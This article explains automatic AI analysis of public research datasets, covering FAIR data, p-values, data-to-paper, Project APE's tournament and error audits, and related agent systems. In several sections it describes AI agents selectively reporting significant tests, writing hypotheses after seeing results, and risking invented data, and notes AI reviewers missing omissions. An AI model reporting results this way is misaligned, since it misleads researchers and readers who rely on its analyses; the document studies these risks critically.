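# Automatic AI Analysis of Openly Posted Research Data

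## What would it mean for posting a dataset to start an AI analysis?

In automatic AI analysis of openly posted research data, AI agents fetch a dataset from a public archive, analyse it and write up the result with little or no human work. An AI agent is a language model that can read files, write and run code, and decide its next step. The archives, called repositories, are online stores where research teams post their raw data, the records they collected before anyone summarised or interpreted them, along with a description and a permanent identifier. Automatic analysis raises the partly engineering question of how much of the path from data to paper can run without anybody asking for it, and the statistical question of how far to believe the results.

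Suppose a university team surveys 2,000 nurses about their shifts and sleep, then uploads the answers with a codebook that explains what each column and code means. This upload is the *deposit*. An hour later, a program monitoring the repository detects the new record (*detection*) and passes it to an agent, which copies the files (*download*). The agent reads in the codebook that 99 in the age column means "no answer" rather than an age, and marks those entries as missing (*quality check*). It chooses a question, such as whether nurses on rotating shifts sleep less than nurses on fixed ones (*choice of question*). Then it runs the tests (*analysis*), drafts a one-page summary and a paper with methods and graphs (*write-up*), and posts both on a public site (*release*) before the team, which spent two years collecting the answers, has started its own draft.

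Only the deposit requires the team. Of the other steps, choosing the question is unusual because nothing in the file determines it. The nurses' answers could support hundreds of questions, and it matters a good deal whether the agent chose its question before or after looking at them.

How automatic the chain is depends on what starts it. At the lowest level, a person picks the nurses' file, gives it to an agent and requests a paper. At the next level, the analysis runs on a schedule. A hospital might have an agent re-analyse its staff survey on the first of every month, whether or not new answers have come in. At the highest level, called triggered analysis, the analysis starts because someone posted or updated a dataset, without anyone requesting it. A program that checks for new deposits every night and starts an agent only when it finds one also counts as triggered, because the deposit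 sets off the analysis even though the check is scheduled. Even then, a person wrote the rule that starts the agent and remains answerable for it.

What starts an analysis is separate from how much of the work the AI does, which is what scales of AI autonomy usually measure. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes a framework that goes through the stages of research and grades systems from assistants for single tasks up to increasingly autonomous "machine scientists". A person can ask for a paper and leave every later step to the machine, while a new deposit can trigger only a table of averages.

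### Why the data are public

Teams post data partly because their funders expect it. The US National Institutes of Health, NIH (2020), adopted a policy that has required researchers since January 2023 to submit a plan for managing and sharing the data they will collect. NIH says sharing lets other scientists check results, access valuable datasets and reuse them in new studies, but it accepts legal, ethical and technical grounds for withholding data. The EU has funded over 130,000 research projects in forty years, and CERN (2026) is leading a project to add AI tools to the open repository that holds EU project data.

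Under the NIH policy, the nurses' team should make its shared data public as soon as possible, and no later than the related publication or the end of the funded period, whichever comes first. If the grant ends before the paper is ready, the team should release the data before the paper. NIH also expects researchers to plan for data that never support a publication.

*Longest running study into open research practices shows strong researcher adoption* (2026) reports on a survey that drew more than 4,700 responses from 151 countries. In it, 80.9% backed open data, but 69.2% said that they get too little credit for sharing it, and fast AI analysis gives them more reason to complain. In *Do we actually need to write research papers at all?*, Mark Hahnel contrasted a plausible-looking analysis that anyone can produce "in minutes" with a polished paper that emerges eighteen months later. Hahnel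 founded the repository Figshare, so he has an interest in data sharing, but he still argued that researchers must keep the decision about when their work is ready to go out. Depositors have made that decision for their data, but few will have had a stranger's machine-written paper in mind when they did.

### What FAIR data and an API let a program do

A public file is no use to a program that cannot find it or tell what is in it. Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016), in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, named four properties that shared data should have:

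- Findable: the dataset has a permanent identifier and a description that search tools can index.
- Accessible: a person or program can retrieve it by a standard route, or can at least learn the conditions for getting it. Sensitive data can therefore be FAIR without being open.
- Interoperable: it uses formats and vocabularies that other datasets and programs share.
- Reusable: it carries a licence, a history of where it came from, and enough documentation for a stranger to work with.

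Wilkinson and colleagues wrote the FAIR principles with machines in mind, years before language models could write analysis code. They argued that people are good at guessing from context what a file is for, but cannot work at the scale and speed that the volume of data demands. They called data that a program can handle alone "machine actionable", and listed what a program must determine when it finds an unfamiliar dataset: what kind of thing it is, whether it is useful for the task, whether the licence and the participants' consent permit the use, and what to do with it. They expected that software would rarely manage all of this, and treated FAIR as a set of steps in that direction.

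In practice, a program would detect a new dataset through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that it can send to another program for structured answers. DataCite, a non-profit organisation that provides permanent identifiers for research data and other outputs, runs a public API that anyone can search without logging in. It leaves out drafts and returns only public, findable records. DataCite's *How can I query the REST API to retrieve results* explains how a single query can list every record registered, created or updated between two dates. Sending that query each morning with yesterday's date is enough to detect new datasets, and it takes little effort. Large aggregators of research records work in much the same way; D4Science's *Datacite* documents one such workflow.

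Some interfaces are now designed for AI agents. The API in *From Static Repositories to Agentic Knowledge Webs* (2026) offers separate requests for a researcher's papers, datasets and code, so that agents can move between them without human guidance. Dataverse, repository software that dozens of institutions use, has a server that connects its datasets to AI assistants. An agent using the server was given the identifier of a Dutch archaeological survey and a request in English. It returned the title, the four files with their sizes and formats, the licence, and the survey's main conclusion that the site showed no sign of archaeological remains.

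That deposit was well described, but many are not. Hahnel, in *Machine-first FAIR*, put the number of academic datasets at over 20 million and gave a typical bad example, "experiment_data_final.xlsx", which a person has to interpret before any program can use it. Emery (2026), in *Open data sharing*, quoted Melissa Haendel of the University of North Carolina on the "data dumping grounds" that sharing mandates have produced, where researchers post their files without making them reusable.

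*Scientific Data Skills* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dataset may be FAIR, fully documented and open to programs while the information about which file to use and what its columns mean is scattered across web pages and papers written for people. An agent may then pick the wrong file or misread a variable, and carry that error into every later step. The paper proposes a package of instructions for each dataset. In its search test, agents with these packages ranked the right dataset first 80.77% of the time, compared with 71.15% for agents without them. The packages made little difference to how well agents understood a dataset once they had found it. Agents met 23 of 24 criteria with the packages and 22 with an ordinary web page.

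### Hahnel's cycle

In Digital Science's *The Perpetual Research Cycle* (March 2025), Hahnel described a possible cycle in which AI turns raw data into papers. Other tools then extract the findings from large numbers of papers to form a new dataset, which AI analyses. In Hahnel's view, each round would yield increasingly refined knowledge. Early rounds would find simple correlations, and later ones would work out causes and predict trends.

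He tried the first step himself. He searched Figshare for a dataset under 100 megabytes that others had cited several times, and chose a database of dam removals in the United States. He gave the files to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic model, and asked for a full-length academic paper with abstract, methods, results, discussion and references. He then asked it to convert the paper into LaTeX, a typesetting format that many journals use. He reported that the layout of the results and graphs needed some tweaking, but that the model had otherwise done "a great job".

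This demonstration covers only one part of the cycle, at the lowest degree of automation, since a person chose the data and asked for the analysis. Hahnel gave no sign of having checked the numbers or the references. Models have improved a great deal since, so the quality of that one paper is no longer very informative. The design of the cycle is a harder problem. If a paper contains a wrong result, the extraction step turns it into an entry in the next dataset, where the next analysis treats it as an observation. Nothing in the cycle as he drew it removes errors. Nor does it explain how repeating the cycle would show that a correlation is causal, which usually takes an experiment or some other new source of evidence. Hahnel has since published AI-written papers on other people's datasets at datasetpapers.com, and his emphasis has shifted to trust, which he wrote in 2026 is the scarce thing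 once plausible analyses are this easy to make.

### P-values, false positives and two kinds of analysis

An agent's summary of a survey will usually rely on p-values, which people often misread. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misunderstandings in every group, including trained statisticians and teachers of methodology.

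Suppose 100 of the nurses have worked both kinds of shift, and 61 of them say they slept better on the fixed one. To judge whether luck could explain this, assume that the kind of shift makes no difference, so that each answer is like a coin toss. Statisticians call this assumption the null hypothesis. If it is true, about 3.5% of samples of 100 will split 61 to 39 or more unevenly, in either direction, so the p-value is 0.035. In general, a p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions of the calculation are true.

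The 3.5% was calculated on the assumption that shifts make no difference, so it is not the probability that this assumption is true. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which gives the American Statistical Association's position, warns against reading a p-value that way, and also against taking a small p-value for a large or important effect. With enough nurses, a difference of two minutes' sleep would produce a small p-value.

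By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05 (5%). The statistician Ronald Fisher first proposed that level as a sign that a result deserved further attention, as Lytsy and colleagues recount. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson then made a fixed threshold into a rule for limiting how often, over many repetitions, researchers get false positives, which are significant results where no real effect exists. If 1,000 agents each test a different effect and none of the effects is real, about 50 agents will still get a significant result.

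That arithmetic works only if each agent fixed its test beforehand, as in confirmatory analysis, where the researcher states a hypothesis and then tests it. In exploratory analysis, the researcher looks through the data for patterns that might suggest a hypothesis. Science needs both, but reporting a pattern found in the data as a prediction that came true invalidates the standard tests, according to *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*. People can do this without intending to deceive, because they easily persuade themselves that they expected what they found. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* attributes this danger to ordinary cognitive bias. *Preregistration of exploratory research* gives the strictest form of the rule, which is that the same data cannot both generate a hypothesis and test it.

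An agent that opens the nurses' file without a question is exploring, even if it writes hypotheses into its draft. But an automatically triggered analysis can still be confirmatory, for example if the team wrote its analysis code before the survey closed and set it to run when the answers arrived. If a person asks an agent to "find something interesting", the analysis is exploratory even though a person started it.

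### Three ways for the results to mislead

The simplest problem is a wrong analysis. The agent might read 99 as an age when it marks a missing value, open the wrong file, or treat two answers from one nurse as answers from two nurses. Someone with the data, the code and some patience can find the mistake.

Selective reporting is harder to catch, because every step may be defensible. The agent compares sleep across shifts for all the nurses, then for women, then for those over forty, with and without an adjustment for children at home, and reports only the comparison with a p-value below 0.05. The code for that comparison runs correctly and gives the same number each time, but a reader would also need to know about the comparisons the agent dropped. Wasserstein and Lazar wrote that p-values picked in this way are "essentially uninterpretable", and asked researchers to disclose how many hypotheses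 they explored and every analysis they ran. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about experiments with agents, where another run costs so little money that it is tempting to keep searching, and a long search can leave no trace in the manuscript.

Mass production from one dataset can do harm even when each paper is correct and reports everything its makers tried. If 500 people point agents at the nurses' file, each sees only their own handful of tests, and nobody counts the total. Some of the 500 will find effects that are not there, and editors and reviewers will still have to read their papers. Matt Spick, an associate editor at the journal *Scientific Reports*, told Requarth (2026), in *The next unit of science*, that he already receives near-identical papers on a single US health dataset once or twice a day.

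## How does an AI system turn a dataset into a manuscript?

Hahnel produced his paper on dam removals by giving a model the files and asking it to write a paper. Research teams that want many papers, or papers they can check, usually split the work into steps and check the result of each one. The order of the steps varies. A system called data-to-paper starts with a dataset and looks for a question, while Project APE, at the University of Zurich, starts with a policy question and looks for data. A third pipeline, in finance, starts with a statistical result and writes the theory afterwards.

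### The steps of data-to-paper

Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, described data-to-paper, a platform that takes a language model through 17 steps from a dataset to a complete paper. A person supplies the data files and a written description of them. With the nurses' survey, the main steps would go roughly like this:

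1. Data exploration: the model writes code to summarise the answers, such as how many nurses work rotating shifts and how many gave no age.
2. Goal and literature search: it proposes a research goal and a hypothesis, perhaps that rotating shifts shorten sleep. It also writes search queries, which the platform sends to a citation database. After seeing what others have published, it keeps the goal or revises it.
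3. Test plan: it sets out how it will test each hypothesis.
4. Analysis code: it writes Python code, and the platform runs the code on the data.
5. Tables: more code turns the output into tables for the paper.
6. Text: it drafts a title and abstract, searches the literature again, and writes the paper section by section. The platform then assembles the sections and adds a watermark saying that an AI wrote them.

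The plan comes before the analysis, which leaves less room for choosing a test by its result. But the model writes its hypothesis after reading summaries of the data, so the test is not strictly confirmatory. If a person supplies the research goal, the platform skips the goal-setting steps.

Each step is a separate conversation. The platform assigns the model a role, shows it only the earlier products it needs, and tells it what to produce. Ifargan and colleagues limited the material because mixing in irrelevant information makes a model more likely to invent things. Ordinary software then checks the answer against fixed rules. For code, it inspects the program's text, catches errors during the run and examines the output, and the model has to correct whatever fails. At some steps, the model then plays a reviewer in a second conversation and asks for changes.

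The platform can also link every number in the paper to the code that produced it. Suppose the paper reports that nurses on rotating shifts sleep 24 minutes less. A reader who clicks on "24" gets a note with the formula, (6.9 − 6.5) × 60. The note links to the table containing 6.9 and 6.5 hours, the table links to an output file, and the file links to the lines of code that wrote it. These links save a checker a lot of searching, but they work the same way when the number is wrong, for example because the code treated the placeholder 99 as a real age.

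### Error rates, and what made them rise

In the final version of their study, published in *NEJM AI* in December 2024, Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony tested the platform on five public datasets. For three, the model chose its own research question. For the other two, it was given the goal of a published study, so the team had a known result for comparison. The table shows how the papers turned out without human help.

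| Data | Goal | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health survey of 253,680 people | Model's choice | 5 | 4 without major errors |
| Twitter interactions between members of the US Congress | Model's choice | 5 | 4 without major errors |
| Coronavirus infections among healthcare workers | Model's choice | 4 | Major data-handling mistakes |
| Treatment of newborns before and after a change of hospital policy | From a published study | 10 | All analyses correct, 2 papers with errors of interpretation |
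| Depth of breathing tubes in children, many prediction models to compare | From a published study | 10 | 90% error rate |
| The same data, fewer models to compare | Narrowed version of that goal | 10 for each of two versions | 10–20% error rate |

From the easier tasks, the team concluded that the platform can write papers without major errors in 80 to 90% of cases. This estimate is based on few papers, and eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The team also found generic phrasing, exaggerated claims of novelty and poorly chosen citations in papers it counted as successes.

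The infection data came in two files, with a different set of time intervals for each participant, and the AI system joined the files wrongly or lumped intervals together. It could not handle that structure reliably on its own, but it produced a sound paper with about 15 short comments from a person. The children's data were easier to handle, but the number of steps caused problems. Most papers were correct when the goal called for fewer models. With the full goal, two or three one-sentence comments per run, usually on the code, were enough to get a correct paper.

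The platform used OpenAI's models from ChatGPT 3.5 to ChatGPT 4, and an open-ended run took about an hour. Open models of the time, such as Llama 2, made too many mistakes to complete a paper. The platform also could not draw figures or follow up on a surprising result. All of these models are now several generations old and have been overtaken by later agents, so the error rates are a historical baseline. By September 2026, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro were running an AI workflow on the data and code behind 4,452 published articles (*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, 2026). For 923 of them, the workflow developed an additional analysis that fitted the article's aims.

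### Project APE

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) at Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab. The project tries to automate policy evaluation because governments adopt far more policies than researchers rigorously evaluate, according to Big Muddy Blog (2026). APE doesn't start with a fixed dataset, so its agent has to find a question that public data can answer.

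*Project APE*, a summary of the lab's published method, names Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, as the main agent. Claude Code proposes questions, and other models rank them. Claude Code then fetches data through public APIs, writes the analysis in the statistical language R, and drafts the paper. If it cannot get the data it needs, it is supposed to switch to another question rather than invent data.

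Most of the papers estimate a policy's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose one state bans rotating night shifts for nurses and its neighbour does not. Average sleep rises from 6.0 to 6.6 hours in the state with the ban, and from 6.1 to 6.3 hours in the neighbouring state. The agent subtracts the neighbour's 0.2-hour rise from the 0.6-hour rise in the state with the ban, and attributes the remaining 0.4 hours to the ban. This is correct only if sleep would have changed equally in both states without the ban. The agent can check whether sleep changed by similar amounts in both states in earlier years, but it cannot observe what would have happened later without the ban.

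Several models then act as advisers and check the draft independently, while others examine its theory, tables, figures, and prose. Simulated referees write reports, and Claude Code revises the paper. The lab uses eleven outside models from seven companies so that no model evaluates its own work. Other checks scan the code for made-up data and rerun it to see whether it gives the same results. Papers that fail these checks receive extra losses in the tournament that follows.

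### The tournament and its judge

APE papers compete against human-written papers from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. In each match, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reads two papers, without being told which one an AI wrote, and picks the better one. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because language models can favour whichever text comes first. The lab chose Gemini partly because a model from Anthropic might prefer Claude's writing.

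A rating system called TrueSkill turns the matches into a ranking. It keeps an estimate of each paper's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after each match. It ranks papers by the estimate minus three times the uncertainty, so a paper with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 13. Subtracting the uncertainty prevents a few lucky wins from taking a paper to the top.

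The project started generating papers in January 2026 and had 1,000 by 13 April, an average of more than nine a day. In February, when it had 264 papers, Big Muddy Blog reported that AI papers won 3.5% of matches against human papers. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reports that human papers were winning 82.9% of matches by April, which leaves at most about 17% for the AI papers. The two rates are not comparable because the lab replaced the judge between the two reports.

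Li tried to find out why the AI papers lose. He had a model summarize each paper's idea in a paragraph of 120 to 150 words, and two models trained on past publication decisions scored these summaries. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite separately scored how well each full paper carried out its idea. Human papers scored 2.23 standard deviations higher on ideas and 0.90 higher on execution. The AI papers did about as well as the human ones on robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with different choices, but much worse at explaining why an effect occurs. Only 7 of the 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution.

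Li attributes about 71% of the quality gap to ideas. That figure is the gap in idea scores divided by the sum of the gaps in idea and execution scores, so it depends heavily on how well the scores measure those two qualities. The models that score ideas learned from the prestige of the journals that published past work, and all the human papers in the comparison come from prestigious journals. The execution scores come from the same model that judges the tournament. Li's results therefore help describe the difference between the two groups of papers, but they are not an independent check on the judge.

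A language-model judge can sort papers by how good they look. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, collected 27,090 evaluations of economics papers from a language model and found that it could tell better papers from worse ones, though with biases. The gap in APE's tournament is wide enough that some of it is probably real. But the tournament compared APE papers with papers of a very high standard, so the gap is weak evidence of how they compare with ordinary working papers.

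It is much harder to tell from a paper's text whether its result is true. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports a test by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden failures of method in AI-made research. The auditors were right 53.7% of the time when they had only the manuscript, little better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time when they had the records of how the work was done. The paper also cites research in which changes in wording shifted AI reviewers' scores even though the content stayed the same.

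AI reviewers are particularly weak at catching omissions, and selective reporting is a kind of omission. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71, and together they caught 93. In all seven errors that every reviewer missed, Litvak had removed information.

The Zurich team did not treat the tournament as a measure of reliability either. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) wrote in September that until then the quality of the 1,000 papers "was unknown to us", although nearly all of them had tournament ratings by April. They had since scanned the whole set with an AI verifier built to look for specific errors. In *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, Cowen (2026) quotes *The Economist*'s report that none of the 1,000 papers was free of errors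 and that 842 had at least one severe error, which in some cases invalidated the main result. A separate exercise on 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals found a grave error in about one in ten, but it used different methods, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

The lab publishes its papers, data, analysis code and failures, which has let outsiders study them. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes one outsider who examined 651 papers for p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until the p-value falls below 0.05. The lab warns against basing policy on the papers, according to *Project APE* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI research systems.

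### Higher scores where the literature is dense

Language models learn from existing text, so they may do better research on topics that many people have written about. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, tested this with the APE papers. On 13 April 2026 he collected 981 AI papers and 41 human ones that had tournament scores. The AI papers averaged 1263 and the human papers 1743 on Elo, a rating scale from chess.

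Zampa measured how crowded each APE paper's topic is by comparing the paper with 1.67 million abstracts of economics papers published since 2000. A language model converted each abstract into a list of numbers, so that abstracts on similar topics got similar lists. For every APE paper, he found the 100 most similar abstracts, weighted each by its similarity, and averaged the weights to get a score. In his main version, the weight is exp((s − 1)/0.1), where s is the similarity between the two abstracts and equals 1 for a perfect match. A perfect match therefore counts as 1, a similarity of 0.9 as 0.37, and a similarity of 0.8 as 0.14. A paper on minimum wages would score higher than one on a rarely studied fishing licence because it would have more close neighbours.

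Among the AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with 45 more Elo points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). Zampa adjusted for how many matches each paper played and how many of its opponents were AI papers. The result held when he changed how quickly the weights fall. For human papers, the same increase in the score was associated with 11 more points (interval −34 to 56).

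Zampa takes this as a sign that agents produce better papers on familiar topics. But the judge is also a language model and may prefer familiar topics itself. He argues that such a preference should also have raised the scores of human papers in crowded fields, and those scores were not clearly higher. This argument is weak because there were only 41 human papers. The interval for them includes the AI papers' 45 points, so the two groups might not differ. When he tested the difference directly, it was statistically significant on TrueSkill but not on Elo. Zampa calls the evidence suggestive and proposes using human judges and a larger, more varied set of human papers.

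The effect is also small compared with the 480-point gap between the average AI paper and the average human one, so an APE paper in a crowded field still usually loses to a human paper. But if Zampa is right about the cause, automation will add most to topics that already have plenty of papers, and less to the neglected policies that APE was meant to cover.

### Starting from the result

In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) took the steps in a different order. According to Penn State, where Velikov works, they were searching company accounts for signals that predict which shares will do well, and did not set out to build a paper generator. A signal might be the ratio of a firm's debts to its sales, or the change in its stock of unsold goods. They built more than 30,000 signals from two commercial databases, so the raw data were not open, but the same method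 would work on any large public table.

Software then put every signal through a standard set of tests. It sorted companies into groups by the signal and compared their later returns, ran regressions, and compared the signal with more than 200 that other researchers had published. Of all the signals, 95, or about 0.3%, passed all the filters. The software wrote a technical report for each of these, including the results.

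Language models were first used at this stage. They named each signal and wrote four complete papers about it, or 380 papers in all. One version attributes the signal to investors' slowness to absorb news, another to companies' production decisions, and a third to the way people's spending changes with the economy. For the fourth, the model could choose any explanation. The returns and statistical tests are the same in all four.

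When the data in one of these papers agree with the hypothesis, that doesn't favour the paper's theory over the alternatives, because the model was given the result before it wrote the hypothesis and could produce three other theories that fitted equally well. Someone who read only that paper would see a theory, a hypothesis that follows from it, and data that agree, which would normally count in favour of the theory. The signal may still be real, because the software applied demanding tests to every candidate. How far to believe it depends on the 30,000 signals at the start, which readers can take into account only if the paper reports them.

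Novy-Marx and Velikov published their code and prompts, and Velikov called the project "an early warning signal" of what AI would do to research. Others have since gone further. *Finance & Econometrics Applications*, a catalogue on Velikov's website, lists 22 finance papers that a later system called ZeroPaper produced from start to finish. It also lists a public template that anyone can use to run the system.

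### Where a person can step in

A person using data-to-paper can influence the manuscript before the model starts, through the description of the data and the wording of the goal. Ifargan and colleagues found that vaguer versions of either could lead to more errors. Depositors who write a careful codebook therefore help later machine analyses. In copilot mode, a person can also comment on a step's output after the automatic reviews. Comments are most useful on the code, since a mistake there affects every table and paragraph that follows.

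APE gives people less opportunity to intervene during the run. In February 2026, a person started each paper by filling in a short form with a policy area, a method, modern or historical data, a preference for safe or adventurous ideas, and a few other settings. The agent then worked without step-by-step approval. Of the APE papers that Li studied, 74% use difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers. Li attributes this to the models' training and to the way the agent searches for policy changes, but the form may also contribute, since it lets a person request a method. *HLER* (2026), which presents a rival pipeline that keeps a person involved, criticises APE's full automation for letting through invented hypotheses and for doing too little to check whether a study is feasible.

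In the finance pipeline, people make their most important decisions before any language model is involved, when they choose which signals to build and which tests those signals must pass. Someone who edits the finished papers can improve the argument but can no longer change how the result was found.

By the second half of 2026, a person could get a long paper from an AI system with very little work. *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (Furman, 2026) describes Paperwright, a system built by the Harvard economist Jason Furman. Someone types a topic, often in one line, and Claude does the rest in a single run. It writes and time-stamps its analysis plan before it has any results, sends the draft to simulated referees, and checks every number and citation against its source. One run produced a 65-page paper on data centres and electricity prices in 182 US counties, which found no detectable change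 in household prices after a county's first data centre opened. Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, writes that AI tools are now "shockingly good" at much of what economists produce. But Furman cautions that nobody has verified or edited his system's papers, that they may contain mistakes, and that they do not express his views.

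## Does any analysis already start without a person asking for it?

For years, observatories and public-health projects have run analysis software that starts automatically when new data arrive, but people chose the question and the method long beforehand. AI agents can choose both, but the best-documented agent analyses of public research data all began with a person's request. The closest thing to an agent that starts work because of new data is a system that reads software logs.

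### Telescopes and virus genomes

The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey telescope in California, photographs the northern sky every few nights. Software subtracts an older image of the same patch of sky from each new one. Anything left over has brightened, faded or moved, so it may be an exploding star or an asteroid, and the software sends out an alert, usually within minutes. Other programs sort the alerts and forward those that match filters astronomers wrote earlier. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile uses the same approach and is designed to handle millions of alerts a night, too many for people to request each analysis individually.

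Outbreak genomics works in a similar way. Nextstrain, a project that tracks how viruses and bacteria evolve, collects genomes that laboratories around the world have shared. Its programs align each new genome with a reference, note where the two differ, and build a family tree of the samples. During the Covid-19 pandemic, this let health officials follow new variants on a public website that Nextstrain updated routinely.

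In these triggered analyses, the program does the same thing every time, so its errors can be measured. For example, astronomers can add fake stars to real images and count how many the software finds. But an AI agent might study shift work and sleep one day and dam removals the next, and its success at one would be a poor guide to its success at the other.

A fixed program is predictable, but it misses things its designers didn't think to look for. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues criticize searches of DNA databases for this in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The usual software finds relatives of a known system and sorts them by features that someone listed in advance. An unusual feature outside the list goes unnoticed unless an expert happens to look, and experts can't look at billions of sequences.

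### The search for odd enzymes

Yoon and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to know whether AI agents could do this kind of search. They chose the reverse transcriptases, a family of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that laboratories use for many kinds of genetic work. Claude agents surveyed the family across 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

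One of the top candidates was an unfamiliar group of these enzymes in jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits next to a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Researchers first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, as an odd repeat of this general kind. Yoon and colleagues report that records of the agents' sessions show Claude found the group by reading the DNA directly and recognising that the repeats were unusual. When the company announced the system in September 2026, nobody yet knew what it did.

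Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the company's scientists as giving "only high-level direction". The analysis was still requested rather than triggered, because people picked the enzyme family, built the software around the agents and started the run. After that, the agents had real freedom, since nobody had told them to look for this kind of repeat. The same search could run again whenever new sequences arrive, and the databases double in size about every four years.

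Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the company's account. He said the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude, Hunt reports. He did not accuse Anthropic of copying it deliberately, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) includes Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them.

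If Mestre is right about the match, the Copenhagen team found the system first, but Anthropic published first. The match alone is weak evidence of copying, because both groups could search the same kind of public DNA data. His doubt about guidance is harder to settle. An outsider can see from the session records how Claude noticed the repeats, but the choice of enzyme family came before the sessions and had already narrowed the search a great deal.

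### Fourteen papers from other people's data

Hahnel wants to cover far more than one family of enzymes. He asks why researchers cannot take every dataset, "run it through a machine", and get a standard object that others can build on. In the summer of 2026, he tried this on a small scale with datasetpapers.com. The getting-started guide for Claude Science, a new Anthropic application, listed analyzing a public dataset as one way to begin. Hahnel downloaded some well-cited datasets from Figshare and gave them to the application, then did the same with datasets on other topics from the repositories Dryad and Zenodo. He had 14 papers when he wrote about the project.

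He calls each one a datasetpaper. It contains the data, code, software environment and figures, and a reader can run it or copy and change it. Every claim has its own address. If the nurses' survey became a datasetpaper, the claim that rotating shifts reduced sleep by 24 minutes would have its own link, a record of its provenance and a note on whether anyone had re-run the calculation. Another program could use that result without reading the rest. The written paper is one way to display the datasetpaper. Hahnel also used a tool called Data Journalist Agent to turn the datasets into popular stories, with evidence linked to each sentence.

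Hahnel chose the datasets, downloaded them and started each run, and the machine then did the quality checks, analysis, figures and writing. The project also notifies and credits the depositors, though it is unclear from his account whether Hahnel or a program sends the notices. So a person requested each analysis, and analyzing "every dataset" remains an ambition.

Claude Science is designed to work with a user present. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an application that runs on the researcher's own computer or computing cluster and connects to more than 60 scientific databases. It drafts a plan and requests permission before using new computing resources. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science*, the user describes the task in plain language and approves each new folder, network address and remote job. A second agent checks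 the claims against the record of what ran but does not repeat the analysis.

Claude Science can work alone for some time between approvals. *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026), by a researcher at the University of Virginia, describes using it on launch day for a literature review and a small data project. It worked for a couple of hours without intervention, though it did not get everything right at the first attempt. A run triggered by a new deposit at three in the morning could stall if it needed a website that nobody had approved.

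Hahnel's way of choosing datasets would also fail for new deposits, because a dataset posted an hour ago has no citations. Older datasets are rarely cited either. *A Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Autonomous Discovery in Geoscientific Data Archives* (Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 analysis in which nearly 90% of archived datasets had never been cited in the peer-reviewed literature. Well-cited datasets are also probably better documented than the rest, so they make an easy test.

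### An archive that answers questions

PANGAEA is an archive of more than 400,000 datasets about the Earth, from ocean temperatures to ice cores. Pantiukhin and colleagues built PANGAEA-GPT to get more use out of the majority that are neglected. An analysis starts when a user types a question. A search agent looks for suitable data, then a supervising agent divides the work among five others, including one for ocean data, one for ecology and one that writes the report.

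In one test, Pantiukhin and colleagues loaded a dataset on microplastics from 34 sampling stations in the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, and told the agents to combine it with a model of ocean currents. The service that supplies the current data rejected the agents' first request because they had asked for data at the surface, and its shallowest layer is at a depth of 0.494 metres. The ocean agent read the error message, changed the depth and tried again. When the user asked how microplastics and currents were related, another agent found less plastic where the current was faster (correlation −0.47, p = 0.033). The team calls this result exploratory. It comes from 21 stations and is not adjusted for other causes.

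In each of the tests, people supplied the data or the question. Pantiukhin and colleagues write that the system "operates reactively". As a next step, they propose agents that would search the archive for long periods without waiting for questions. An agent might compare every temperature profile from one region with a model of the same waters. A consistent gap could mean that an instrument had drifted out of calibration, or that the ocean had a feature the model lacked. Agents could also work out what the columns in badly documented old files contain and write the missing descriptions. Experts would review whatever the agents flagged.

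The team calls this idea speculative and says it would first need better detection of invented results, automatic filtering of chance correlations, and procedures for human review. The filtering would be a large job, because running one test on each of 400,000 datasets could produce up to about 20,000 false positives.

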